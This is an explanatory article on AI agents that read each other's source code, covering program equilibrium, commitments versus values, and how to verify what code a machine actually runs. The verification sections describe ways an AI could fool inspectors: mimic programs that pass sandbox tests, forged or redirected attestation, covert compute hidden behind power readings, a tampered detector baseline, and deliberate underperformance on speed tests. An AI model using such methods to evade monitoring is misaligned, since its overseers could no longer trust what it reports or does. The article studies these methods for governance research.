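# Reading an AI agent's source code to verify its values

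## What an inspector of source code is trying to establish

When a program makes an agent's decisions, its source code, the text of its instructions, is in principle a full description of how that agent will act. Since the 1980s, a fairly small group of economists, logicians and AI safety researchers has studied what happens when agents can read one another's code before they deal with each other. Much of this work concerns promises, because an agent that reads another's code can sometimes prove what the other will do. Nobody has a general method for determining whether reading the code could also show what the other agent values.

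Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a useful case in which four billion people have a fatal disease that only a material called substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with an AI from another dimension, which cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and can turn S into paperclips. The two sides have never met and never will again. Each gets one chance to seize an extra share of S, but doing so destroys some of it.

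Suppose, going beyond the essay, that humanity sends an AI to act for it, and each side may read the other's code before either moves. The inspector is the agent that reads the code, and the candidate is the agent whose code it reads. Here the inspector works for humanity and the candidate is the paperclip AI, although the candidate is also reading the inspector's code.

### Commitment, disposition and value

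The inspector most urgently needs to know what the candidate will do in this deal. The code may contain a commitment, which is a binding rule that fixes what an agent will do in specified circumstances, whatever it wants. "If the other program takes no extra S, take none" would be a commitment, as long as nothing elsewhere in the code can override it.

The inspector might also want to know the candidate's disposition, which is how it would act across a range of possible situations. These include situations that the deal does not mention, such as one where nobody would notice the seizure, or one where there was a hundred times as much S to divide. The inspector might also want to know the candidate's value, which is what it pursues for its own sake and so what guides it where no commitment applies. This candidate values paperclips.

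An agent's values don't determine whether it will keep a deal. A paperclip AI with the right rule in its code will keep the deal while caring nothing about the four billion people at stake. If a humane agent's designers distrusted strangers, it might run a program that always seizes instead.

A human parallel appears in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), which borrows it from the philosopher Warren Quinn. In Quinn's example, a man is in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees switched off. He does this reliably, but playing radios need not appeal to him at all. Another philosopher, Chris Heathwood, distinguishes a bare disposition to act from genuine attraction to a thing. A commitment can work on an agent much like the radio compulsion. The agent's conduct is dependable, but an observer can learn little from it about what the agent finds worth having.

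Writers do not all distinguish commitments from dispositions in the same way. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines a commitment mechanism as a way of binding oneself that others can see, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. It defines commitment ability much more broadly, as the extent to which an agent can give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches its own picture of itself. This includes dispositions as well as commitments.

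### Why hidden code leads to defection

The division of S is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the inspector and the candidate each choose to cooperate (leave the extra share alone) or defect (seize it). Each pair in the table lists the inspector's payoff first and the candidate's second.

| | Candidate cooperates | Candidate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Inspector defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

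In Yudkowsky's version, the inspector's numbers are billions of lives saved and the candidate's are paperclips gained. Each column is a small utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

Suppose first that neither side can see the other's code. If the candidate cooperates, the inspector gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the candidate defects, the inspector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. It is also better when the inspector is uncertain. If the candidate cooperates with probability p, the inspector averages 2p by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, by defecting, so defecting is better by 1 for every p. The same reasoning applies to the candidate, so both defect and get 1, when they could both have had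 2 by cooperating. In the story that gives the game its name, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, defecting means confessing. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would rather both stay silent than both confess.

The argument assumes that p stays the same whichever move the inspector makes. Readable code removes that assumption, because the candidate's program can take the inspector's program as an input and respond to it. Suppose the candidate cooperates with probability q against a program that cooperates with it and probability r against one that defects. The inspector then gets 2q from cooperating and 1 + 2r from defecting, so cooperating is the better move when q exceeds r by more than one half. If the candidate always cooperates, q and r are both 1, and the inspector gets 3 from defecting and only 2 from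 cooperating. The inspector therefore has a reason to cooperate only if the candidate's cooperation depends on the inspector's. Game theorists have built a theory on this, centred on program equilibrium, a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone.

To learn whether a program contains such a dependence, an inspector could run it on a few inputs, but a test covers only the inputs tried. A proof can cover every input at once. It is a chain of statements, each an axiom or derived from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a machine can check it line by line. For a very simple program, a proof is easy to find. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of DefectBot, a program that receives its opponent's source code, ignores it, and returns "defect". DefectBot has one instruction, and a short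 proof establishes what it will do against any opponent.

The candidate's values could also offer a way out of the dilemma. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including sympathy for the other side. Suppose the inspector has misjudged the candidate, and the candidate values each billion human lives as much as w paperclips. If the inspector cooperates, the candidate now gets 2 + 2w by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the inspector defects, the candidate gets 3w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if w is greater than one half. Such a candidate would cooperate without a binding rule, even if the inspector defected. The inspector would have to find the size of w in its code.

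### What a promise leaves open

For this one deal, a commitment from the candidate is worth more to the inspector than knowledge of its values. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* distinguishes two reasons why rational agents end up in outcomes that all of them would rather avoid. Sometimes an agent has private information, such as how much its utility function favours peace over fighting, and cannot or will not disclose it. In other cases the agents know everything relevant but still cannot commit themselves. Clifton's standard example of the second is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paperclip AI's values are no secret, so an inspector that found "maximise paperclips" in the code and understood it perfectly would have learned that the candidate has every reason to seize the S.

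A commitment covers only the cases it names, and the candidate's values determine what it does in the rest. A rule about the extra share of S does not stop the candidate from spoiling the S it hands over, or from copying itself onto the inspector's computers while the two are in contact. Someone has to think of these cases beforehand and write them in. Leskelä sees the same weakness in simple automatic commitment devices, which are easy to verify because they are simple, but for the same reason can't implement most interesting contracts. Her example is nuclear deterrence, where unforeseen details such as odd weather led to mistaken near-launches.

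People disagree about how much an AI's values matter. *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 essay on future robots by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that people should care far less about what robots want than about whether robots share a workable law with us. Someone choosing a country to move to looks for low prices, people they know and like, and protection from theft and violence, rather than the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. Hanson thinks it hardly matters what robots want if they get it mainly through trade that both sides accept. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, grants this for ordinary differences of taste but holds that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them.

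The reply seems right about how large the benefit would be. Hanson's argument is stronger as advice about what to insist on, but it assumes that robots will keep obeying the law, and he allows that immigrants might vote the law away or revolt if they were unhappy enough. Whether an agent will obey the law once it could safely break it depends on its disposition, and no particular contract settles that.

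### What it means for a value to be in the code

An inspector that wants to know the candidate's values has to decide what to look for. That depends on what it is to have a desire, which philosophers disagree about.

An inspector's task is easiest if the code stores the agent's objective. For example, the code might define a utility function that counts paperclips and a routine that picks the highest-scoring action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a real example, the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model, which is a neural network that generates text, with a file of plain English sentences recording what the agent has observed and what it wants. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the language model that goal along with the agent's important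 memories, and the agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

Philosophers who hold that a desire is a stored representation add that the representation must have the right causal powers. A sentence about parties in a file that no routine opens would not be a desire. The same content can also have different functions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about, and that the difference is crucial for safety. In the candidate's code, a variable called "paperclips" might hold a target or a tally. The inspector can tell which only by tracing how the rest of the program uses it.

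A value could also be in the code as a pattern of dispositions, with no line that mentions it. On the account that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The Smallville agent also meets this definition, since its rounds of the town tended to produce a party. But because the definition ties desires to beliefs, the same conduct can fit more than one combination of the two. A candidate that leaves the extra S alone may care about the sick, or it may believe that the S is contaminated. An inspector who has the code can do better than someone who only observes the candidate, because the inspector can ask what the program would do if told that the S is pure. However, by Rice's theorem, no single procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program.

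In the loosest sense, an agent has a value if that value is part of the best explanation of what the agent does. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) more cautiously treats the usefulness of such descriptions as good evidence of real agency. A familiar worry is that Dennett's view gives desires to a thermostat, since we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 70 degrees. Dennett answers that talk of wants has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Chalmers accepts that the thermostat has a goal in a thin sense. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) sets a stricter test for agency, which also requires the system to adapt its behaviour robustly, across a range of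 environments, to achieve coherent goals.

For the paperclip AI, as Yudkowsky describes it, all of these accounts would presumably give the same answer. They could give different answers for a messier agent, whose code might store no objective that anyone can find even though its conduct is easy to explain by supposing that it has one. Chalmers compares the inspector's task to a problem David Lewis set in the 1970s, which was to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man named Karl from all the physical facts about him. For an AI, the inspector starts from computational facts, which are much easier to get than facts about a brain. But there is no complete theory for inferring goals from those facts, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

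### The early expectation of transparent AIs

Many of the people who first imagined AIs reading each other's code did not expect it to be this hard. The formal idea predates AI safety as a field. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the economist Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s imagined idealised computers exchanging their code before a game, but still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

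According to Leskelä, early discussions in AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would come from understanding the basic principles of intelligence. Such systems might be elegant inside, and perhaps transparent to any similarly intelligent reader. "Checking each other's source code" became shorthand for AIs understanding each other in this way. If an AI's goals were also contained in a compact utility function, two AIs could combine their goals rather than only make deals.

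The computer scientist Wei Dai worked through that last step in a 2008 mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*. Two AIs that want to cooperate can trade, which uses resources on bargaining and enforcing contracts. Or they can jointly build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it everything they own. They would then only need to check, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this "much easier than proving or verifying what source code an existing AI is running", and suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one for these benefits. The scheme requires values in the stored-objective sense, because it averages the AIs' utility functions.

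Leskelä doubts that the expectation fits the AI that companies have built. Progress has come mostly from training systems in ever larger and more complex environments, and much less from insight into the building blocks of thought. The resulting systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. They may even understand one another less well than humans do, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them for social life. She allows that AIs might redesign themselves to be readable if they expected to benefit from being trusted. But an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before the redesign, and a reader of the new code would miss it. Clifton adds that for very complex agents, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run simulations of them that take a lot of computation. Barasz and colleagues describe programs that cooperate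 by reading each other's code, but they call the perfectly reliable exchange of code in their set-up artificial.

Part of what these writers imagined now exists, though in a form few of them had in mind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models play by writing programs, and each program receives its opponent's source code before it acts. The models wrote code that parses the opponent's program and adapts to it. However, the players exchange only these programs, so neither side can inspect the language model that wrote the other's program, or any values it may have.

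## Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

A proof that a program will cooperate doesn't help the inspector if the candidate runs a different program. The paperclip AI could write a short, harmless program, hand it over, and leave the decision about the extra S to some other code. Formal results about agents that read one another's code assume that the code shown is the code that runs. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni suggested that advanced AIs might be able to copy themselves and let others inspect the copies. A reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake. One of the three replied that, as far as they knew, no paper on open-source game theory (the study of games between players who can read each other's code) really discusses how an agent could get enough evidence that it has the other's actual code.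 They had assumed that advanced AIs might find a way people can't foresee, but acknowledged that such AIs might just as well find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

Researchers on AI conflict illustrate the gap between code and behavior with two robots that play a single Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons at the same time. Suppose the first robot reads the second robot's program, proves that it returns "cooperate", and therefore cooperates. If the program's output doesn't control the second robot's arm, the arm can press "defect", giving the second robot a payoff of 3 and the first a payoff of 0. The proof was correct, but it covered only the program's text. An inspector also has to know that the second robot's machine runs that program and that the output determines the move. These are facts about physical objects, and the inspector can learn them only from observation.

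### Reading, replaying and testing

The most direct method is to read the program off the machine. The inspector copies the contents of memory using a debugger, or a probe that records the processor's electrical signals, then reconstructs a readable program from the machine instructions and proves properties of it. This works if the inspector controls the instruments, but a candidate that controls the machine may feed the debugger a stored image of the harmless program. Current AI hardware gives the inspector little help. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the activity counters on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

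Replay lets an inspector check a computation without reading live memory. The candidate logs each operation with its inputs and result, and the inspector recomputes part of the log on a machine it trusts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a separate processor that would do this alongside the AI chip. The developer declares either the whole computation in advance or each matrix multiplication and data transfer as it happens, and the extra processor recomputes a random portion of each result.

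Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating. If a fraction f of the logged steps is false and the inspector recomputes k steps at random, it finds at least one false step with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With one step in a hundred false, 300 checks find one about 95 per cent of the time. With one false step in a billion, the same 300 checks almost always miss it, though a single false step can change "cooperate" to "defect". The inspector would have to know which steps are decisive and recompute them every time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as another open problem. A log also covers only what has already happened, so it can't verify the paperclip AI's only move in advance.

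The inspector can also use its copy of the code to predict how the original will behave. It runs the copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment on its own hardware, records how the copy responds to various messages, and sends the same messages to the original. If the copy includes the original's memory and current state, a mismatch is strong evidence that the two programs differ. A match is much weaker evidence that they are the same, because the candidate may be a mimic, a program designed to pass the inspection despite having values the inspector would reject. A mimic can run the harmless program as a subroutine, pass on its answers during the test, and use other code to choose its own move. This takes some extra computing, so an inspector that knew exactly how fast the candidate's machine was might notice a delay.

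### Attestation and proofs of execution

Hardware attestation is already in commercial use. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it currently works. When software starts inside the environment, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the code, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A remote inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one computed from the code the candidate handed over. For AI work, the inspector needs separate reports from the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the checks succeed.

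*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still classed attestation for AI governance as needing more research, mainly because NVIDIA's version on the H100 chip covered one GPU at a time, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. The newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, which removes part of that obstacle, though not for a whole data centre.

An attested program can still run code that the inspector has not seen. The signed measurement covers the software that the hardware loads at launch. If that software later fetches instructions from a file or a network, the signature does not cover them, so the inspector has to confirm from the code that this cannot happen.

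A more serious weakness is that the candidate may own the machine. Chip makers have generally preferred low overhead to resistance against physical attack, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so an inspector has to judge a machine's physical setting separately from its attestation reports. For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small, cheap circuit board that sits on a server's memory connection and discards chosen writes. The encryption on these servers hides data but does not record how recent it is, so the processor accepts old contents as new. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge its attestation reports. The paperclip AI owns its hardware, so it has the same physical access as that attacker, and humanity has no reason to trust whoever made its chips.

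Attestation can also succeed when the inspector is connected to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that joins attestation to an encrypted connection. An attacker lets the client verify a genuine server and silently redirects the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

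Cryptographic proofs of execution remove the need to trust a chip. The candidate runs a program P on an input x, gets y, and produces a string that a checker can use to verify that P(x) = y. In a zero-knowledge proof, the string reveals only that this claim is true, so the candidate can keep parts of P private.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would not solve the robots' problem, because P(x) can equal "cooperate" while the arm presses the other button. The proof also does not show how much computing the candidate did. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider can hide a small language model inside the declared structure of a large one. The provider pads the small model with weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour) that contribute almost nothing, and the proofs remain valid.

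### Showing that nothing else runs

Even if the inspector has proved that the candidate runs the declared program, B, the candidate may also be running another program, C, and C may be the one that seizes the S. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements in the same way. Inspectors have to check that an operator's declared uses of computing are as described, and that there are no undeclared uses, either on machines they know about or in hidden data centres.

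Evidence that a candidate runs program B cannot rule out that it also runs another program, C. A candidate with more computing power could run both and produce the same logs, signatures and proofs as one running B alone. The inspector therefore needs an upper bound on the candidate's total computing capacity and an account of how all of it was used. Governance researchers call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above a certain size. The developer verifies every workload in its data centres and shows that they add up to the total capacity.

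Even an honest operator's declared computation may not match what its chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could give the same explanation to hide undeclared computation that made up a third of the total.

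The inspector can use up the machine's spare capacity instead of asking where it went. Say the candidate's machine can do A = 100 billion operations a second and program B needs 60 billion. The inspector requires the candidate to run B alongside a filler task that needs the remaining 40 billion. The filler must be hard to do but easy to check, such as finding inputs whose hash, a scrambled fingerprint of the input, falls below a target. With a good hash function, the best known method is to try one input after another, and the inspector can check each answer with a single hash.

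If each try takes 1,000 operations and the deal lasts ten seconds, the spare capacity allows 400 million tries. The inspector sends 10,000 puzzles that need 40,000 tries each on average. Luck averages out over many small puzzles, so the total number of tries typically varies by only about 1 per cent. If the candidate diverts 4 billion operations a second to C, the filler gets 36 billion and takes 11.1 seconds instead of 10, which the inspector notices.

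If C needs only 0.4 billion operations a second, the delay is a tenth of a second, which could be due to chance. The code that matters may be far smaller, since DefectBot has a single instruction. Filling the machine can stop the candidate from secretly running a second large AI, but it can't rule out a one-line override. To rule that out, the inspector has to rely on attestation or replay.

The method also depends on the figure for A being correct and on the candidate having no faster way to do the work. The table shows how many billions of operations a second are left for C if either assumption fails. In every row, the candidate finishes both B and the filler on time.

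| The candidate's secret | True capacity | Used by B | Used by filler | Left for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Extra hardware | 140 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| A method that halves the cost of the filler | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| A method that halves the cost of B | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

A speed test shows only the least that the machine can do, because a candidate can perform badly on purpose, for instance by discarding some of its results. The missing upper bound has to come from evidence that the candidate does not control, such as a count of its chips.

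Monfared and colleagues tried filler tasks on real GPUs, assuming that neither the chip nor its host computer could be trusted. Hash puzzles alone would leave idle a GPU's special units for matrix multiplication, which makes up over 90 per cent of a language model's arithmetic. They therefore added large matrix multiplications, along with chains of calculations that a chip cannot speed up by working in parallel and a test of whether data sits in the GPU's own memory. Each challenge includes a fresh random number so that the candidate cannot prepare answers in advance. They describe the results as indicators of use rather than proofs.

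Every operation uses electricity, so a power meter gives evidence of how much computing took place, but it can miss hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a trusted meter would fail to rule out, as a fraction β of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Hidden work has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. If declared work takes up a fraction h of capacity, and hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast, β cannot exceed (1 − h)γ. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, γ can be 2. With B at 60 per cent of capacity, the candidate could therefore hide work equal to up to 80 per cent of the machine's capacity in the declared format, although only 40 per cent of the machine's time is free. At h = 1 the limit is zero, which is a reason to fill the machine with declared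 work.

Hidden work also has to fit within the uncertainty about energy, but this is a loose constraint. Even in a fixed number format, the energy per operation varied by roughly a factor of two, depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A cheat can run the declared work on numbers that take less energy and use the saved energy for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues put the worst-case bound on hidden work at β = 1.16, and in a demonstration they hid 0.41 of a machine's worth of work behind an energy total that looked consistent with the declared work. Re-running the declared work on the inspector's own chips would lower the bound to about 0.34, but only if the inspector also knew the clock speed of the candidate's chip, which no deployable method can yet establish. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. The lowest figure they reached, 0.059, also assumes that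 the hidden work is one of two particular kinds of neural network computation.

An inspector can learn more from detailed patterns in a chip's supply current than from its total energy use, at least about large hidden jobs. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of an NVIDIA H200, recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and built a detector that flags anything different. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which AI training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

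The detector is vulnerable to an operator who tampers with the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson simulated this by adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows in the recording. The detector then missed every window of a run in which training shared the chip with permitted work, and the inspector saw no sign of a fault. Testing the detector with openly run training did not reveal the tampering, because the detector still caught that training.

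All these instruments monitor a machine the inspector already knows about. They cannot detect a second machine elsewhere, and the paperclip AI could keep one anywhere in the universe.

### Trust in the mechanism and trust in its surroundings

According to recent writing on deals between humans and AIs, any such check requires two kinds of trust. The inspector has to trust the mechanism that does the checking, such as a signature scheme or a proof checker, and its surroundings, meaning everything else that must be true for the result to bear on the promise. For the robots, the mechanism might be a signed measurement of the second robot's program. Trusting the surroundings includes trusting that the program's output is wired to the arm and that no other computer can move the arm.

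People can become very confident in a mechanism because they can attack it, repair it and compare it with independent versions. Confidence in its surroundings usually rests on looser evidence, such as an institution's record or a search of a building. The mechanism and its surroundings also interact. In the DDRop attack, someone next to the machine could corrupt the mechanism. In the redirected connections that Sardar's group studied, the mechanism gave a correct report about one machine, but the client was connected to another.

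Baker and colleagues would supplement chips and sensors with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider these the most readily available checks, and expect that people will be able to get around the technical ones until research has advanced a good deal. Human sources mainly help to establish facts about the surroundings, such as whether a hidden data centre exists, because keeping one secret usually involves many people. If an AI runs its own machines, there may be no staff to interview.

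The inspector may do better to reduce what it has to know about the surroundings. Suppose each side submits a program to a computer that they built together and can both watch, and only this computer can release the S. (In a more ambitious version, the two sides build a joint successor agent.) The paperclip AI can then compute whatever it likes on its own hardware without affecting the division, and the inspector no longer needs a figure for A. But this authenticates only the submitted program. The AI that wrote it is still running on its own hardware, and the inspector knows no more about that AI's code than before.

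## Checking a promise by comparing or running programs

The inspector and the candidate each submit a program to the shared computer. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Game theorists call this a program game. The two programs are in program equilibrium if neither side can raise its payoff by replacing only its own program.

This is the usual test for a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome, except that the players choose programs instead of moves. An inspector that switches programs can change both players' moves, because the candidate's program reads the inspector's new program and may respond differently.

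Several people arrived at this idea separately. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used Binmore's picture of players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, with each number encoding a player's entire program. Just before publication he learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea again in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

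### Cooperating only with an exact copy

All four authors used essentially the same program, later called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It checks a syntactic property, meaning a property of a program's text, without predicting what the other program would do.

CliqueBot needs its own text to make the comparison, but it can't store a complete copy, because a program that contained all of itself plus further instructions would be longer than itself. Howard solved this by writing the program in two halves. The first half is a list of instructions, and the second half is the same list in quotation marks. The instructions use the quoted list to check that the opponent's first half matches it and that the opponent's second half is the same list in quotation marks. Howard's version in the programming language BASIC has 18 lines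 of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and an end marker.

Howard also used the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If the candidate submits anything else, the inspector's CliqueBot defects, and the candidate gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The same holds for the inspector, so neither gains by switching. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

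Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. A defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two copies of DefectBot are also in program equilibrium, because the best reply to DefectBot is to defect.

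### The terms that programs can enforce

The same method can enforce many other agreements. Tennenholtz's folk theorem (a folk theorem is a result about which agreements threats can sustain) identifies exactly which ones. It uses each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player when it responds as well as it can. In the division of S, the threat point is 1 for both sides. The inspector can always get at least 1 by defecting, and the candidate can keep it from getting more by defecting too.

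According to the theorem, a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if the players can produce it with some choice of moves, which they may randomise independently, and it gives every player at least its threat point. To enforce such an agreement, both sides submit the same text, which lists each player's part. If the other program's text matches its own, each program plays its side's part. If not, it punishes the other player by defecting, which here holds that player to its threat point.

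Suppose the agreement has the inspector cooperate with probability x and the candidate with probability y. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The inspector's average payoff is therefore 1 + 2y − x, and the candidate's is 1 + 2x − y.

| Inspector cooperates | Candidate cooperates | Inspector's average | Candidate's average | Sustainable? |
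|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 100% | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 2.5 | Yes, barely |
| 100% | 40% | 0.8 | 2.6 | No |

The candidate could therefore propose a program under which humanity always leaves the extra S alone and the candidate seizes it two times in five. If humanity had no better offer, it would be rational to accept, since 1.2 is more than 1. The programs would enforce this agreement as reliably as an equal one. The theorem does not determine which agreement the two sides will choose.

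### How one changed comment ends cooperation

Suppose the inspector and the candidate both submit CliqueBot, but the candidate's copy includes a programmer's comment, which the computer ignores. The programs follow the same rule but their texts differ, so both defect and each side gets 1 instead of 2. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces would have the same effect and would split a population into groups that cooperate only among themselves. In episode 49 (Filan, 2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives another example of one rule written in two ways. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate".

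This weakness matters less if the two sides can talk first, because one can send the other a program's text and ask it to submit exactly that. It matters more when people write their programs at different times, or when the programs do much more than play a single game. The mistake also leaves neither side open to exploitation, though both lose the gains from cooperation.

Looser comparisons can lose that safety. A program could accept any text from a list, but its author would have to make sure that every program on the list cooperates in return. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine, or section of code, that each program uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The inspector's program would then have to establish that the candidate's program uses that subroutine, not just that it contains the code. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their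 opponents' texts for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Running the other program

The inspector's program can run the candidate's program instead of comparing texts. It gives the candidate's program the inspector's code as input and copies the move that it returns, so differences in comments and spacing don't matter. This works if only one side runs the other's program. Howard described a program on a fast computer that always has time to predict a slower program's move and then plays the same move. Against it, the slower program gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

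If each program runs the other before deciding, neither ever finishes, because the inspector's program runs the candidate's, which runs the inspector's, and so on. A step limit stops the loop but doesn't produce cooperation. Suppose each program simulates the other for up to a million steps and defects if it gets no answer. The simulated program needs a million steps for its own simulation before it can answer, so both programs run out of steps and defect.

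*Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) proposes another approach, which is to look for moves that are consistent with both programs' rules. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several consistent answers or none. For example, if two programs copy each other, both could cooperate or both could defect.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop using a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two such programs meet, the simulations continue until one program cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain copies that move. Both programs therefore always cooperate, even if their values of e differ. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that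 starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

To see whether the candidate could gain by submitting something else, suppose its program cooperates with probability p against the inspector's. The inspector's program cooperates outright with probability e and copies a cooperative move with probability (1 − e)p. Putting x = e + (1 − e)p and y = p into the candidate's formula gives an average of

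1 + 2[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)p.

If e is less than 1/2, the candidate's expected payoff rises with p, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. At e = 1/2, every p gives 2. Above 1/2, a candidate that always defects gets 1 + 2e, which is more than 2. The candidate therefore gains nothing by deviating as long as e is at most 1/2, a limit that depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which raise the limit to 2/3.

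The average number of nested simulations, m, depends on e, the probability that a run needs none. With probability 1 − e, a run needs one simulation, followed on average by m more. So m = (1 − e)(1 + m), which gives m = (1 − e)/e. For e = 0.1, the average is 9, although about one run in 200 needs 50 or more.

A smaller e leaves the inspector less exposed to a defector but takes more computation.

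| e | Average number of simulations | Inspector's average against DefectBot | DefectBot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Unlike CliqueBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. Most of its extra computation is repetition, which Oesterheld suggests a compiler (software that translates and optimises code) could recognise and skip. But the program can cooperate with a much wider range of opponents. Oesterheld proves in a 2022 note that it cooperates with several programs that rely on mathematical proofs about their opponents, whereas CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. This program can also run a large neural network whose workings nobody understands.

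The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever its opponent does. A program that defected against CooperateBot would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a serious flaw, because the opponent might have chosen at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that defected against CooperateBot would then face defection whenever it met the second program.

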